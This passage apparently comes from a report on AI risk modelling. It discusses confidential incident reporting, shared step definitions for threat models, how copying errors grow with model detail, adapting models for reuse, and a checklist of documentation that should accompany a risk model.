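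Companies may also stay silent because reporting a dangerous scenario before they have a defence against it could bring lawsuits or bad publicity. Participants therefore suggested legal protection for good-faith disclosures. They pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began because airlines hesitated to give information directly to their regulator. A similar neutral body could collect reports of AI incidents and tell modellers when an assumption has failed.

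Even organisations willing to share everything about their models need common terms for the steps. In cybersecurity, two teams can both refer to the categories in MITRE ATT&CK and have a fair idea of what the other means. Jackson and colleagues find no equivalent for biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation or loss of control over AI. One team's "acquires the materials" might include getting past a supplier's checks, while another team makes those checks a separate step. A regulator that combined the first team's estimate for acquiring the materials with the second team's estimate for getting past the checks would count the checks twice. A shared list of steps would help, but SaferAI's treatment of hiding from defences shows that each model would still have to define success at every step.

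### Which failures come from detail

Copying errors become more likely as a model grows. If each value has a 1% chance of being copied wrongly, the chance of at least one error is 8% for eight values, 28% for 33, and 87% for the 200 that each SaferAI expert supplied in a round. Greater detail also leads to more lost connections between parameters and more disagreements over where one step ends and the next begins.

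Accidentally doubling a direct estimate doubles the answer, but a mistake in one parameter of a large model may do no harm. Most of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters, for example, have little influence on its forecasts.

The mistakes in newspapers had a different cause. Reporters passed on a date without saying which milestone or percentile it referred to, or whose estimate it was. Adding parameters to the model would not have prevented this, because the missing detail was in the description of its output.

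A model with too little detail is hard to reuse when the recipient's situation differs from the author's. If officials in a smaller country want to adapt the invented 2% yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack from the start of this report, a direct estimate gives them nothing to adjust. With the three-part version, they can replace five serious attempts a year with two and get 0.8%, provided they have reason to think the other two numbers still apply. The seven-step version would also let them adjust for better defences, but they would have to check seven definitions first. It therefore makes sense to split a model meant for reuse where conditions are likely to differ between users and to leave the rest whole.

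Whatever its size, a model should travel with:

- its code and input data, with a version and a date, and one complete run that the recipient can reproduce
- the unit, definition and source of every parameter, including the name of whoever judged it
- the rule for drawing parameters together, or the saved draws from the simulation
- a definition of success at each step, with a note of anything counted inside another step
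- for every result, the exact milestone or harm, whether it is a mode, a median or an average, whose settings produced it, and what it assumes about the world
- the purpose the authors built it for, and the uses they advise against
- the assumptions most likely to expire, and the name of someone who will answer questions about them
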